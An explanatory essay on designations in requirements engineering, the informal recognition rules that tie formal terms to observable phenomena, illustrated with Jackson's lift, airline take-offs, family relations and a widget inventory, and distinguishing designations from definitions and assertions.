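# Designations: tying the terms of formal specifications to observable phenomena

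## What a designation is and where the idea comes from

A designation is an informal rule that fixes which things, events or states in the world a formal term stands for. Michael Jackson, a British software methodologist, and Pamela Zave, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, developed the idea in the 1990s within requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve where it will be used. A formal description consists of symbols with strict rules of inference, so a reader or a program can check whether a conclusion follows. These rules do not connect the symbols to the world, so designations are needed to do that. They are as necessary in formal rules for an AI agent as in those for a lift controller.

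Take a short rule about people:

∀y ∃!x Mother(x, y)

The rule means that for every person y there is exactly one person x such that Mother(x, y) holds. A geneticist who takes Mother to mean the woman from whose egg a person grew will call the rule true. A school secretary who takes it to mean any woman with a mother's legal rights over a child will call it false, since some pupils have two mothers in that sense and some have none. They cannot settle this by logic, because the same deductions are valid on either reading. For example, given Mother(Ann, Carl) and Mother(Beth, Carl), it follows from the rule that Ann and Beth are the same person. A school database that enforced the rule would reject Carl's second mother, or merge two women into one record. The geneticist and the secretary may agree on every fact about Carl's family, but neither can say whether the rule is true until somebody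 tells them what Mother stands for.

### The lift, its machine and its environment

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, begins by distinguishing the machine from its environment. The machine is the computer and the software that the developers will write for it. The environment is the part of the world where the machine will work and where people will judge its effects. His example is the controller of a lift (elevator), whose environment includes the floors, the shaft, the motor and winding gear, the doors, the car, the buttons and indicator lights, and the passengers.

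The machine and the environment both contain phenomena, meaning events, entities, states and relations that an observer can recognise. A passenger leaving the lobby is a phenomenon of the environment alone, and the position of the disk drive's heads belongs to the machine alone. Other phenomena, called shared phenomena, belong to both. When the controller turns the motor on, a single event happens in the machine and in the motor switch, even if the programmer and the switch manufacturer have different names for it. Similarly, the state of the sensor at floor 2 is both a bit in the machine's store and a condition of a device in the shaft. The machine and the environment can affect each other only through shared phenomena. The machine controls some of them, such as the motor events, and the environment controls others, such as the sensor's state, which changes because the car has moved.

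The customer for a lift has little interest in motor switches. The customer wants the car to come to a floor when somebody presses the button there. That is the requirement, R: a condition on the environment that the customer wants made true. But the car's position and velocity are not shared with the machine, so the machine can neither read nor set them directly. It has to rely on regularities in the environment that hold whatever the machine does. A claim that such a regularity holds is an environment assertion, E, and observation can refute it. Jackson gives four for the lift, "among others":

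- If the motor comes on with its polarity set upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The car can move only vertically in the shaft, from one floor to the next.
- While the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below a floor to 0.25 inch above it, the up-sensor at that floor is on.
- If the motor goes off while it is raising the car, the car rises a further 8 inches and halts.

The specification, S, is a condition on shared phenomena that the machine can satisfy by itself. Here the machine must set the polarity upwards, turn the motor on, wait until the up-sensor at the wanted floor comes on, and turn the motor off. If the car starts from below, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches under the floor. If the machine cuts the motor at once, the car travels 8 inches more and stops a quarter of an inch low. If the machine reacts late and the car climbs up to half an inch before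 the motor is cut, it stops somewhere between a quarter inch low and a quarter inch high, still within the sensor's range. So if the customer will accept a quarter inch either way, S also needs a time limit, which is 0.5/v seconds for a car rising at v inches per second. Jackson gives no speed for the car, but he does give the form of such a limit. A specification must reduce to statements of two kinds: the machine must bring about an event e within a time t once some condition c holds, or it must not let e happen while c holds. In both, the machine controls e and can work out whether c holds from the shared phenomena so far.

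He writes the relation among the three descriptions as

E, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the environment. Jackson insists that this is an entailment and not the implication E ∧ S ⇒ R. Unless it were a tautology, the implication would be one more claim about the environment, and it might be true for reasons that nobody had written down. For the entailment to hold, E and S must state everything the argument uses. Under the third assertion in the lift example, the sensor is on within a certain range, but it may also be on elsewhere. A sensor that came on 20 inches below the floor would satisfy all four assertions, and the car would stop a foot short. The reasoning in the last paragraph therefore relied on a fifth assertion, that the sensor is off outside its range, which is presumably one of Jackson's "others".

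E and R both describe the environment, but in different grammatical moods. E is in the indicative, which states what is so, while R and S are in the optative, which expresses wishes. E describes the environment as it will be once the machine is running, which may differ from the environment the developers first studied. People change their habits around a new system, and if the developers forecast those changes wrongly, E will be false.

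Some requirements are impossible for any machine to meet. Suppose the customer also wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out before reaching the requested floor. This rule is easy to formalise, but with conventional lift equipment the machine cannot detect which passenger pressed a button or which one has just left, so no S would yield this R. Meeting the requirement would mean changing the environment, which Jackson counts as a different job from software development.

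### Tying a term to the world

The requirement is about a car coming to a floor, and the third assertion is about distances from a floor position. Someone has to specify what those words refer to, including which edge of the car is measured against which edge of the floor, before anyone can say that the lift meets R, or even that E is true. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a car that stops a quarter of an inch low is "at the floor".

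A designation does this for one term at a time. It pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what the term stands for. Jackson gives a one-line example:

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the genetic mother of y

The left side is what he calls a ground term, a formal term whose meaning comes from the world rather than from other formal terms. The right side is the recognition rule, written in ordinary language. The term is true of a given pair exactly when the rule fits that pair. The word "genetic" was chosen with some care, and it settles the dispute between the geneticist and the secretary. The rule about exactly one mother is now a claim in biology, and the secretary needs another term with its own designation. Not every term needs a designation. Once Mother and a matching Father have theirs, a writer can formally define Grandmother as the mother of somebody's mother or father.

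The right-hand side has to be informal, because the terms of a formal rule would themselves need to be tied to observable phenomena. Jackson concedes that, as a result, no recognition rule is perfect. Even with a carefully drafted rule, an observer may be unable to tell whether it applies in some hard cases. He asks that this uncertainty be acceptable for the system in question.

Designations make it possible to show that a description is wrong. The University of Washington course slide *Using designations* names refutable statements as their benefit and gives an example rule: if x is human and Mother(x, y) holds, then x is female and y is human. A woman who calls herself her dog's mother is not a counterexample under Jackson's designation, but without a designation a reader could not tell whether she was one.

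A designation plays the same role as an interpretation in logic, which assigns things and relations to formal terms and so makes formulas true or false. The requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde makes this comparison when he reviews Jackson's work in *From Worlds to Machines*. He says that a designation corresponds to an interpretation whose domain has to be the problem world. A logician's interpretation assigns to Mother a set of pairs, and any given pair is either in the set or not. A designation instead tells an observer how to find out which pairs belong. Unlike a set, it can be vague, and two observers can apply it differently.

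### Why the computer is already formal

Programmers get by without writing designations for registers and instructions. Jackson's explanation is that although hardware is as informal as any other physical object, its designers have made it so regular that for practical purposes a programmer can rely on the manual. A programmer who reads there that an instruction sets register R1 to the value in register R5 doesn't wonder what counts as a register or whether the statement has exceptions.

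Engineers have formalized only the part of the environment that is shared with the machine. Elsewhere, people use words such as "sale" and "payment" in different senses, and one person's usage may change from day to day. Even where everyone agrees on the sense, it can be hard to decide whether a word applies, and almost any general statement has exceptions its writer did not foresee. Jackson contrasts two uses of "hit". Witnesses may be unsure whether one car hit another, but there is no doubt about whether a typist hit a certain key, because the keyboard's circuits provide an objective test. He concludes that it is reasonable to demand formality in a specification, which mentions only shared phenomena, and that the fundamental difficulty lies in the requirements.

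The argument seems sound, though the certainty is narrower than the example may suggest. The keyboard signal establishes that the key went down, but not who pressed it or whether they meant to. Likewise, in the lift, the machine can detect with certainty that the sensor reads "on", but the claim that the car is near the floor belongs to E and can be false.

### How the idea developed

By then Jackson already had a long career in software design. He is the J in JSP and JSD, two methods for designing programs and systems, and Archives of IT's *Michael Jackson Full Interview Transcript* (2019) credits him with five books between 1975 and 2001. As early as 1978, according to van Lamsweerde, he argued in a conference paper that the entities and events of interest at the requirements stage belong to the real world around the software. Researchers still went on producing diagrams and specification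 languages without making clear whether these described the software or the world.

Zave recalls that she and Jackson felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some basic issues, including control and what it means to refine a requirement. They presented their first joint answer, "Domain Descriptions", in January 1993 at the first IEEE symposium on requirements engineering (Zave's own page dates the paper to 1992). When Jackson introduces designations in 1997, he refers the reader to this paper and to his 1995 book, *Software Requirements & Specifications*, a lexicon of short essays. Jackson gives the outlook behind designations in a passage from the book, quoted by Verhoeff (2003) in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*. He writes that mathematics is only a tool for software developers, and that the central task is to identify and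 describe the phenomena among which the machine must function.

Also in 1995, Jackson and Zave's "Deriving Specifications from Requirements" worked through one small problem from start to finish, the control software for a zoo turnstile, and made writing designations the first step. Two papers of 1997 gave the idea its settled form: "The meaning of requirements", by Jackson alone, and "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", by Zave and Jackson. Zave sums up the second by saying that for requirements the environment is not the most important thing but the only thing. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary, takes its definitions from that paper and defines a designation as an informal description of what an atomic formal term referring to the environment means. In 2000 Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Jackson and Zave condensed the framework into "A Reference Model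 for Requirements and Specifications". The papers of 1993, 1995 and 2000 each won a prize ten years later as the most influential paper of their conference.

David Parnas and his colleagues independently developed a similar framework, the four-variable model. It distinguishes the quantities in the environment that a system monitors and controls from the software's own inputs and outputs. It also separates what nature imposes from what the system must maintain, much as Jackson separates E from R. Jackson's framework seems to have spread more widely than designations have. Van Lamsweerde, who admires both and describes his review as a personal account, reports that many courses now teach Jackson's picture of the world and the machine. He calls designation an "often neglected aspect of formalization", although some modelling methods, including his own, now require a written explanation for each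 item in a model.

The problem of tying terms to observation is much older than software engineering. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means no more than the operations by which people measure it, so that length by measuring rod and length by light signals are strictly two concepts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap relied on correspondence rules, sentences that link the theoretical terms of a science to terms for what people can observe, and that give the theoretical terms only a partial meaning. Designations resemble both ideas, but unlike Bridgman, Jackson treats the lift car's position and the sensor's state as two phenomena and links them by a claim that can fail. If "the car is near floor 2" simply meant "the sensor at floor 2 reads on", the third assertion about the lift would be true by definition, and a stuck sensor could never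 refute it. Carnap's rules are meant to give some meaning to terms such as "electron" that nobody can apply by looking, whereas Jackson allows ground terms only for phenomena that people can recognise reliably. Neither the turnstile paper nor "The meaning of requirements" lists Bridgman or Carnap in its references.

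## Choosing phenomena and writing recognition rules

A customer's first account of a problem is full of nouns and verbs. If ground terms may stand only for phenomena that people can recognise reliably, many of those words will not do. Jackson calls it a serious mistake to assume that a word must denote such a phenomenon just because it is handy in conversation. He does not number the steps for finding better terms, but his advice amounts to a procedure:

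1. List the candidate terms, starting with the words that customers and users already have.
2. Reject any term whose instances an observer cannot tell apart or cannot recognise reliably.
3. Keep the smallest set of terms that suffices to define the rest.
4. Write a recognition rule for each term in that set.
5. Probe each rule with hard cases, and redraft it where it leaves too much open.
6. Decide how much of the remaining uncertainty the system can tolerate.

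The order is idealised, since a hard case may send the writer back to the list. The Danish computing scientist Peter Naur advised projects to write a terminology document before anything else, maintain it daily and stick to it. In *DOMAIN*, a personal lexicon of computing terms, Dines Bjørner (2026) recalls teaching this advice to his students. He also divides the contents of a domain into endurants and perdurants, which helps the writer include events as well as things in the first list. An endurant, such as a plane, is something an observer can see and touch whole at any moment, while only a fragment of a perdurant, such as a take-off, exists at any moment.

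### Why "flight" fails

Suppose the system is to manage an airline's services. A formal description that treats flights as individuals needs a way to tell whether flight a and flight b are the same flight, because the logic allows anyone to count flights and to substitute one for the other if they are the same. "Flight" seems the obvious first term because everybody at the airline uses it, yet Jackson raises four situations in which airline staff could not agree on the count. The table lists each situation with the events at the runway.

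| What happens | Why the number of flights is in doubt | What an observer at the runway sees |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancels a service | The timetable lists one flight, but no plane left | Nothing |
| One plane flies the first leg and another plane flies the second | Passengers hold one flight number, but two planes flew | Two take-offs, two landings |
| The airline combines two services | Passengers hold two flight numbers, but one plane flew | One take-off, one landing |
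| Two planes fly a crowded shuttle service at the same time | The timetable lists one departure, but two planes flew | Two take-offs, two landings |

A booking clerk and a mechanic would count differently, each for good reasons. The rule "every flight has exactly one plane" is true under some of their counts and false under others, so nobody can check it. There is no such trouble in the right-hand column, and that is where Jackson finds his ground terms:

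Plane(p) ≅ p is a plane

TakeOff(e, p, t) ≅ in event e the plane p takes off at time t

Land(e, p, t) ≅ in event e the plane p lands at time t

The individuals here are planes, events and points in time, which observers can reliably tell apart. A writer can then recover some of the usefulness of "flight" by formally defining a trip as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing.

However, these three terms cannot express a rule about refunds for cancelled flights, because a cancelled flight has no take-off. Jackson claims only that such definitions will serve "at least some of our purposes". An airline that wants the refund rule needs another ground term, perhaps one for an entry in the published timetable, which is easy to count because the airline wrote it down. In a passage that Verhoeff collected from Jackson's 1995 book, he warns that too much abstraction in the wrong places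 produces a specification of an abstract problem instead of the customer's real one. A writer who keeps only the most reliable terms and forgets what the customer asked for makes this mistake.

The time of a TakeOff is also imprecise by a few seconds, because a plane's nose wheel leaves the runway before its main wheels. The rule could read "the last wheel of p leaves the runway at time t". Under that rule, a plane that bounces on touching down has landed, taken off and landed again within a second or two. A scheduler will want to exclude bounces, perhaps by requiring that the plane climb to a certain height, but an engineer who studies wear on landing gear may want to count every one. The two should use separate terms, each of which can be reliable.

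### The smallest set that suffices

A description may need only a few ground terms. Jackson lists words for biological relationships, including mother, father, uncle, brother, aunt, niece, granddaughter and second cousin, and observes that {male, female, parent} is enough to define them all. A mother is a female parent. A person's sister is a different person who is female and shares a parent with them. An aunt is a parent's sister, and second cousins are people who share a great-grandparent but no nearer ancestor.

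A set of two designations, Mother and Father, can define Parent, since a parent is one or the other, but it cannot define aunt. A childless woman is nobody's mother, so a description built on these two terms cannot identify her as female, or as anyone's aunt. Dropping "male" and defining it as "not female" would make it true by definition that everyone is exactly one of the two, and then no intersex person could count as an exception. If both terms are designated, this remains a claim about people that observation can refute. "Smallest" should therefore mean that the writer has removed every term that the others can define without assuming a claim about the world.

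Whether a set of terms suffices also depends on what the terms are used for. Jackson's three terms cover only biological relationships, so they can't describe an uncle by marriage. A system that handles inheritance would need a term for marriage, with its own recognition rule and hard cases.

Using few terms limits error. Jackson compares good designations to a strong, narrow bridge between the environment and its description. The description connects to the world only through its ground terms, and each formal term matches the informal reality imperfectly. He points out that this mismatch limits how accurate the claim that a system meets its requirements can be. As a rough example, if a proof relies on five ground terms and observers misapply each of them in one situation out of a hundred, they misapply at least one term in up to five situations out of a hundred. In those situations the conclusion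 may be false even though every step of the proof is valid. With twenty such terms, the figure rises to as many as twenty in a hundred. The writer can reduce it by using fewer terms or terms that people seldom misapply, and Jackson's procedure does both.

A short list of designations also lets readers see which parts of the environment a requirement concerns. An engineer who has written the list can no longer dismiss a counterexample by saying, in Jackson's words, "Well, it all depends on what you mean by X".

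### Redrafting the mother rule

Mother does not have to be a defined term. Somebody who never needs aunts or cousins may prefer to designate it directly, and Jackson uses it to show how a recognition rule improves under questioning. The obvious first draft is

Mother(x, y) ≅ x is the mother of y

This leaves the reader unsure whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count. The second draft, "x is the natural mother of y", excludes both. But it does not settle surrogacy, where one woman supplies the egg and another carries the child, because either could be called the natural mother. In the third draft, "x is the genetic mother of y", the mother is the woman who supplied the egg. Jackson then breaks his own rule by imagining "some nightmare future" in which a child inherits genes from more than one mother.

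That future has arrived. In mitochondrial donation, which the United Kingdom has permitted since 2015, a child gets nuclear DNA from one woman and a small amount of mitochondrial DNA from another, so that the child does not inherit a disease. A fourth draft could read "x is the woman from whose egg cell y's maternal nuclear DNA comes". This settles which woman counts as the mother, but it is harder to read than the third draft.

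In each round, the wording changed because of a particular case on which two competent readers could have disagreed. Nothing looks wrong with "natural" until someone considers surrogacy. These cases come from people who know the subject, so a writer who drafts alone will probably stop too early.

The later drafts are more precise but not better for every purpose. A maternity ward that has to match babies to the women recovering there needs "x gave birth to y". People in the delivery room can apply that rule with hardly any doubt, and in a surrogacy it identifies the right patient, whereas the genetic rule would identify a woman who may not be a patient there.

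### How good is good enough

Jackson asks that a rule be good enough for present conditions and for any that arise during the system's working life. His example is deliberately crude:

Bird(b) ≅ b is a bird

This rule for recognizing birds may be all that anyone needs in a children's zoo, because the keepers know which animals are birds and none of their animals is a borderline case. The same rule is useless for a system that supports the study of evolution, because the researchers also study animals on the way to becoming birds, and where to draw the line is one of their questions. Whether the rule is adequate therefore depends on which animals observers will meet and what they will do with the answer.

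The system's working life matters in the same way, because a rule that works today may fail later even if its wording stays the same. An appointments system that a clinic installed in 1997 and scrapped ten years later could use the term "genetic mother" without trouble, but a national register of births begun in the same year could not, at least not without an amendment, since it has to include people born through techniques that nobody was using when it started.

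Jackson says that the uncertainty must stay at an acceptable level, but he gives no figure and no method for finding one. The acceptable level seems to depend on how often observers will meet a hard case and what will happen if they misjudge it. If a zoo's staff disagree over whether an unhatched egg is a bird, they may order slightly too much feed, so the rule can leave that case unsettled. If people disagree over whether a lift car is "at the floor", someone may step into a gap, so that rule needs a limit in inches.

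If a hard case is rare and awkward to exclude, the writer can leave the recognition rule as it is and either record a ruling on the case beside the rule or name the person who will decide when it comes up. Either is better than leaving observers to decide separately. A project can measure whether its observers agree.

### The thing or its measurement

Many terms also require a choice between the thing the customer cares about and a reading that indicates it. In van Lamsweerde's example of a controller for a car's handbrake, the requirement is that the brake be released when the motor's speed physically rises, a condition he calls MotorRaising. The controller has no access to that condition, so the specification refers instead to a variable the controller reads, motor.Regime, having the value "up". Similarly, in the four-variable model of Parnas and his colleagues, the software's inputs are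 only "images" of the quantities that matter in the environment.

It makes sense to designate the reading because any two people who look at the variable will give the same answer, which is the purpose of a recognition rule, and because the machine can use the variable too. One reason to designate the motor's condition instead is that the customer wants a car that moves off smoothly and does not care about variables. The lift's stuck sensor has already shown a second, logical reason. If MotorRaising simply meant that the variable has the value "up", no broken sensor could make the description false.

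Jackson gives a case where the confusion had serious consequences. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, a light on the control panel indicated that a certain valve was shut when it was open. The requirement was simple enough:

IndicateValveShut(v, t) ⇔ ValveShut(v, t)

In words, the indicator for a valve shows "shut" exactly when the valve is shut. But the indicator actually depended on the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, so it would have been right as long as the valve responded to the magnet. Jackson counts the indicator among the contributory causes of the accident, and says that the lack of a clear designation for ValveShut made the mistake easy. That is plausible. A designation would not have changed the wiring by itself, but somebody would have had to write down the missing environment assertion, that the valve is shut whenever the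 current is off. An engineer who read it might have asked what happens when a valve sticks.

The failure of the London Ambulance Service's dispatch system in 1992 involved two substitutions of this sort. According to Hinds (2008), in *Model-Guided Fieldwork*, an Oxford thesis on how observing people at work can inform software requirements, the new program sent the nearest available ambulance, which it located by satellite, and so used distance in place of travel time. But drivers knew the traffic of their own region, and as the program drew them away from it they took longer to reach patients. Satellite coverage was also incomplete. When an ambulance dropped out of range, the program treated the lost signal as a lost ambulance and assigned another one to the same incident. Some patients waited up to 11 hours, and the system was in full operation for less than a day. Hinds blames the developers'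 ignorance of what dispatchers and drivers really did, and better designations alone would hardly have fixed that. But to write a recognition rule for "the ambulance that can get there first", the developers would have had to ask a driver.

It is usually safest to designate both the thing measured and the sensor reading, and to connect them by an assertion that can be false, although this adds a term and a claim to check. Jackson's lift example has one term for the car's position and another for the sensor. Sometimes, though, the customer cares about something that can't be observed. In van Lamsweerde's example, the controller should respond to the driver's wish to drive off. Rising motor speed is an imperfect stand-in for that wish because the speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that relied on it alone could release the brake when the driver didn't want to move.

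For some terms, the record itself is the right thing to designate. Hinds recounts the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of a suicide prevention centre, whose staff classified a death as "suicide" when the evidence would support a professionally defensible case for it. They could reopen the file if new evidence turned up. A specification could use either of two ground terms here. One applies when the person meant to die, which often no living person can be certain of. The other applies when the centre's file, at a given time, lists the death as a suicide, which any clerk can check. An office that reports the centre's caseload needs the second term, while a researcher into the causes of suicide needs the first, together with an estimate of how often the file is wrong.

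### Cases that nobody foresaw

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that no amount of redrafting can give an empirical term a rule with no hard cases left. However carefully people fix the use of "cat", they have not decided what to call an animal that looks and behaves like a cat and then grows to a gigantic size. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, which a sharper rule can remove. Open texture remains because a writer can only close the gaps she has thought of, and unforeseen cases are always possible.

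The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. A rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a park plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought the doubt came from more than missing information. Until the toy car turns up, nobody has weighed the child's pleasure against the quiet of the park, so the rule's makers have no settled intention for an observer to discover. Some hard cases for a designation are like this. When the airline's staff argue about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, they may find that they have never decided who should get a refund.

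Hinds makes a related argument, based on Wittgenstein's writing on rules. A mathematician asks a theologian to accept that all men are mortal and that Socrates is mortal because he is a man. The theologian replies that he cannot apply the rule without knowing how to recognise a man. If the mathematician gives him a rule for that, the theologian can ask for a rule for applying the new one, and so on for ever. In practice the chain stops at something the rule's users regard as common sense. The mathematician then asks whether the theologian must call Jesus Christ mortal, since he was a man. The two would probably first settle what they think is correct, and then decide that the rule did not apply or needed revision.

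Jackson answers that a recognition rule need only be good enough. This deals fairly well with the regress in which the words of each rule need rules of their own. A designation has to end in words that its users already apply in the same way, even if a determined sceptic could keep asking what those words mean. Runway staff do not need a rule for recognising a wheel. But the writer has to know that the users share the common sense on which the rule rests. Everyone believed, for example, that they shared a meaning of "mother", and they did not.

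Asking only that a recognition rule be "good enough" is a sound answer to open texture, within limits. No rule can cover every conceivable case, but a rule can cover nearly all the cases that will occur in one place over a limited number of years. A veterinary clinic's database, for example, does not need a rule that allows for a gigantic cat. But calling a rule "good enough" means predicting that few hard cases will occur, and a designation provides no evidence for that prediction. The hard cases a writer has already collected are a poor guide to how many will follow, because they do not include the ones nobody has imagined. The prediction is most trustworthy where the phenomena change slowly or where engineers keep them regular, as they do with planes and runways. It is least trustworthy where people gain from producing new cases, such as a near-vehicle built to avoid a city's vehicle tax.

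Hinds's last example bears on a different claim, that designations make descriptions refutable. If people settle the verdict first and fit the rule to it afterwards, they can always dismiss a counterexample as a case to which the term never applied. A rule that is good enough in ordinary use does not prevent this. Observers can prevent it only by recording whether the term applies before they know which answer would save the description.

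### Whether designations assume one reality

The phrase "x is the genetic mother of y" seems to presuppose a fact that is the same for every observer. Some critics regard that as a philosophical mistake running through all of requirements engineering. Potts and Newstetter, two researchers in the field, claimed that its traditional research rests on positivism, often without its practitioners noticing. Most versions of positivism treat scientific observation as the model for all knowledge. Potts and Newstetter contrasted positivism with fieldwork that tries to understand a workplace as its own members do, and wrote that if the two were irreconcilable, the field would have to repudiate one of them.

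Hinds, who wanted to use such fieldwork, replied in a chapter that also appeared in the journal *Requirements Engineering*. He disputed the claim that the field has positivist foundations at all. Among other views, he rejects naive positivism, the view that an analyst can simply read formal structures off the world. If that were so, he observes, getting from informal needs to formal statements would be trivial, but leading researchers treat it as one of their hardest problems. He concludes that arguments such as the theologian's are reasons not to ignore where a formal description came from and how people use it, but do not make formalisation impossible.

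The dispute concerned the field in general, but Jackson's practice holds up fairly well against it. He spent a page asking whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, which he would not have done if he believed that the world came already divided into flights. The practice also doesn't depend on settling the philosophy first. Maibaum (2005), in *The Epistemology of Validation and Verification Testing*, explicitly bases an account of requirements validation on the logical empiricists, the philosophers Hinds's opponents had in mind. Singh and Chopra, in *Requirements Engineering as Science in the Small*, liken requirements work to natural science because it develops models of small universes, though they grant that requirements work prescribes while science describes. A follower of either view could write the same designation for a take-off as Hinds would.

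Some of the objection survives, and how much depends on the term. For a valve, agreement among observers is only evidence. Everyone in a control room can believe that the valve is shut, because they all rely on the same light, while it is open. A designation of ValveShut is useful because it allows for that error. To this extent the practice does assume a world that does not depend on its observers, and it is hard to see how an engineer could do without that assumption. "Sale", "payment" and "officially a suicide" are different because whether they apply depends partly on what the relevant people accept under their own procedures, and one office may accept what another would not. "p is a payment" is therefore a bad recognition rule, even if everybody who drafted it understood it perfectly. A better rule names the office and the procedure, such as "the accounts department has entered p as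 received".

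## Keeping designations, definitions and assertions apart

A designation ties a term to the world through a recognition rule, such as "the accounts department has entered p as received". The rest of a description consists of definitions and assertions that use such terms. A definition introduces a new word for something the writer could already express, and an assertion is a claim about the environment. Jackson asks that every term in every description be either designated or defined, so that each can be traced, directly or through other terms, to something people can observe.

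A designation is a decision about how to use a term, so it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for a definition. Only an assertion can turn out to be false. People therefore need a different test for each:

| Kind of statement | Question to ask | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Can observers tell when the term applies? | Two storekeepers watch the same delivery and disagree about whether stock has moved |
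| Definition | Can a writer replace the term everywhere with the words that define it? | The replacement still contains the term |
| Assertion | What observation would show that it is false? | Nobody can name one |

### Expected stock and actual stock

Jackson illustrates the difference with an inventory system for a warehouse of widgets. He begins by designating stock movements:

WidgetMvmt(t, e, m) ≅ e is a stock movement of m widgets that takes place at time t

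The number m is positive when the warehouse receives widgets and negative when it issues them. From this one ground term he defines the stock that ought to be there:

ExpectedWidgetStock(t, s) ≝ s = (∑ tm, e, m | WidgetMvmt(tm, e, m) ∧ tm < t • m)

The right-hand side adds up the quantities m of all the movements that happened before t. Suppose the warehouse receives 100 widgets on Monday and issues 30 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday. Then the expected stock on Thursday is 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. Nobody can observe an expected stock. A clerk who reports an expected stock of 50 means that the earlier movements add up to 50, and could have said that instead with more effort.

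On Thursday a storekeeper counts the widgets and finds 47. So far this contradicts nothing, because the description has terms only for movements and sums of movements. The storekeeper could not even record the count in it. Jackson therefore designates a second phenomenon, which people can observe independently of the first:

WidgetStock(t, s) ≅ at time t the number of widgets in the warehouse is s

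With both terms available he can make a claim about the warehouse:

∀t, s (WidgetStock(t, s) ⇔ ExpectedWidgetStock(t, s))

He reads this as the assertion that the stock changes only through stock movements, with no theft, no evaporation and no spontaneous creation of widgets. The count contradicts it, because for Thursday and s = 47 the left side is true and the right side is false. The assertion could still be true if the storekeeper miscounted, or if the clerk's figure was wrong and Tuesday's issue was really 33 widgets. Either way, the manager has a discrepancy to explain.

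If a writer expands ExpectedWidgetStock in the assertion, the formula becomes WidgetStock(t, s) ⇔ s = (the same sum), which looks almost exactly like the definition. The differences are the symbol in the middle and that WidgetStock has its own recognition rule. A project could automate a check that no term has both a recognition rule and a definition. If a term has both, the supposed definition is really an assertion, and someone should check it by observation, in this case by counting the widgets.

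How much the no-theft assertion rules out depends on the recognition rule for WidgetMvmt. Jackson explains a movement as the receipt or issue of widgets into or out of the warehouse, which leaves open whether a thief carrying off three widgets counts as an issue. If the staff decide after the count that it does, then there was a fourth movement, of −3, the expected stock was 47 all along, and the assertion is true again. Only widgets that appeared or vanished without passing through the door could then refute it. A rule that covers only movements authorised by a storekeeper prevents this reclassification and fits Jackson's reading better.

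The sum also starts from zero, so the assertion assumes the warehouse was empty before the first movement. Suppose a firm buys a warehouse with 12 widgets already in it and starts tracking movements that day. After the same three movements it should hold 62 widgets. If it holds only 50, the count agrees with the formula even though 12 widgets are missing. The fix is to choose a starting time t0, count the stock s0 at that time, and assert that the stock at any later time is s0 plus the movements since t0. This needs no new ground term, since WidgetStock already covers the opening count.

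### Two conditions on a definition

Logicians have stated more exactly what keeps a definition from making a claim. Patrick Suppes gave two criteria in his textbook *Introduction to Logic* (1957). Eliminability requires that every sentence containing the new term have an equivalent without it. Non-creativity requires that adding the definition not allow anyone to prove a sentence in the old vocabulary that could not be proved before.

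Jackson treats definitions as eliminable abbreviations, which a writer can always expand until only ground terms remain, and he concludes that they may not be recursive. For example, if a writer defines an ancestor of y as a parent of y or a parent of an ancestor of y, the word "ancestor" remains after every expansion. In a language with sets, a writer can avoid the recursion by defining the ancestor relation as the smallest transitive relation that includes Parent.

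Non-creativity is easier to violate by accident. Suppose a writer who has designated Mother wants a short name for a person's mother and adds:

m(y) = x ⇔ Mother(x, y)

The new formula implies that everyone has exactly one mother, the rule that the geneticist called true and the school secretary called false, even though it looks like harmless shorthand. It fits the University of Waterloo glossary's description of a definition as a formal description of a term that uses other defined or designated terms. It is also eliminable, because "m(y) is a doctor" can become "some x is a doctor and Mother(x, y)". But in ordinary logic a function such as m has exactly one value for each y. Since m(Carl) is equal to itself, the formula yields Mother(m(Carl), Carl), so Carl has a mother. If Mother(Ann, Carl) and Mother(Beth, Carl) both hold, then Ann = m(Carl) = Beth, so Carl has only one. The same proof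 works for anyone else.

The proof depends on a line that no reviewer would have thought to check against the facts. The specifier can fix this by stating the one-mother rule explicitly as an assertion, after which m adds nothing, or by doing without m. Jackson's ExpectedWidgetStock avoids the problem because it is a relation between times and numbers, and defining a new relation by a formula that doesn't contain it always satisfies both of Suppes's criteria.

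### Getting useful words back

Definitions make up for much of the vocabulary that strict designation excludes. "Flight" failed as a ground term because airline staff could not agree on how to count flights, but take-offs and landings are countable, and Jackson builds a trip out of them. There is one trip i for each choice of plane p, events e and f, and times t1 and t2 such that

Plane(p) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ TakeOff(e, p, t1) ∧ Land(f, p, t2) ∧ ¬∃g, t (t1 < t < t2 ∧ Land(g, p, t))

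The last condition prevents a take-off from being paired with the landing of a later trip. Without it, a plane that took off and landed on Monday and again on Tuesday would also count as having made a trip from Monday's take-off to Tuesday's landing. The same definition introduces the predicates TripPlane(p, i), StartsTrip(e, i) and FinishesTrip(f, i). Jackson uses them to define further terms, such as a trip's start time, which is the time of its take-off.

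Unlike the definition of ExpectedWidgetStock, this one introduces new individuals as well as a new predicate. A strict logician might object that this changes how many things there are, which an earlier sentence may already have settled. The usual answer is to treat a trip as the list (p, e, f, t1, t2), so that statements about trips are statements about planes, events and times. Consistent with this reading, Jackson does not allow trips in designated terms, because nobody can observe a trip independently. For example, a writer may not designate Diverted(i) as "trip i was diverted". The writer has to designate observable things, such as the destination on the filed flight plan and the airport where the plane lands, and define Diverted in terms of those.

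A definition can still be a poor choice for its purpose. If a plane takes off and crashes into the sea, and the recognition rule for Land excludes crashes, then by definition no trip took place. A safety office that counted only accidents within trips would miss the worst ones. Observing the crash can't prove the definition false, so the office has to notice the problem by asking what it wants the word for, and then write a different definition.

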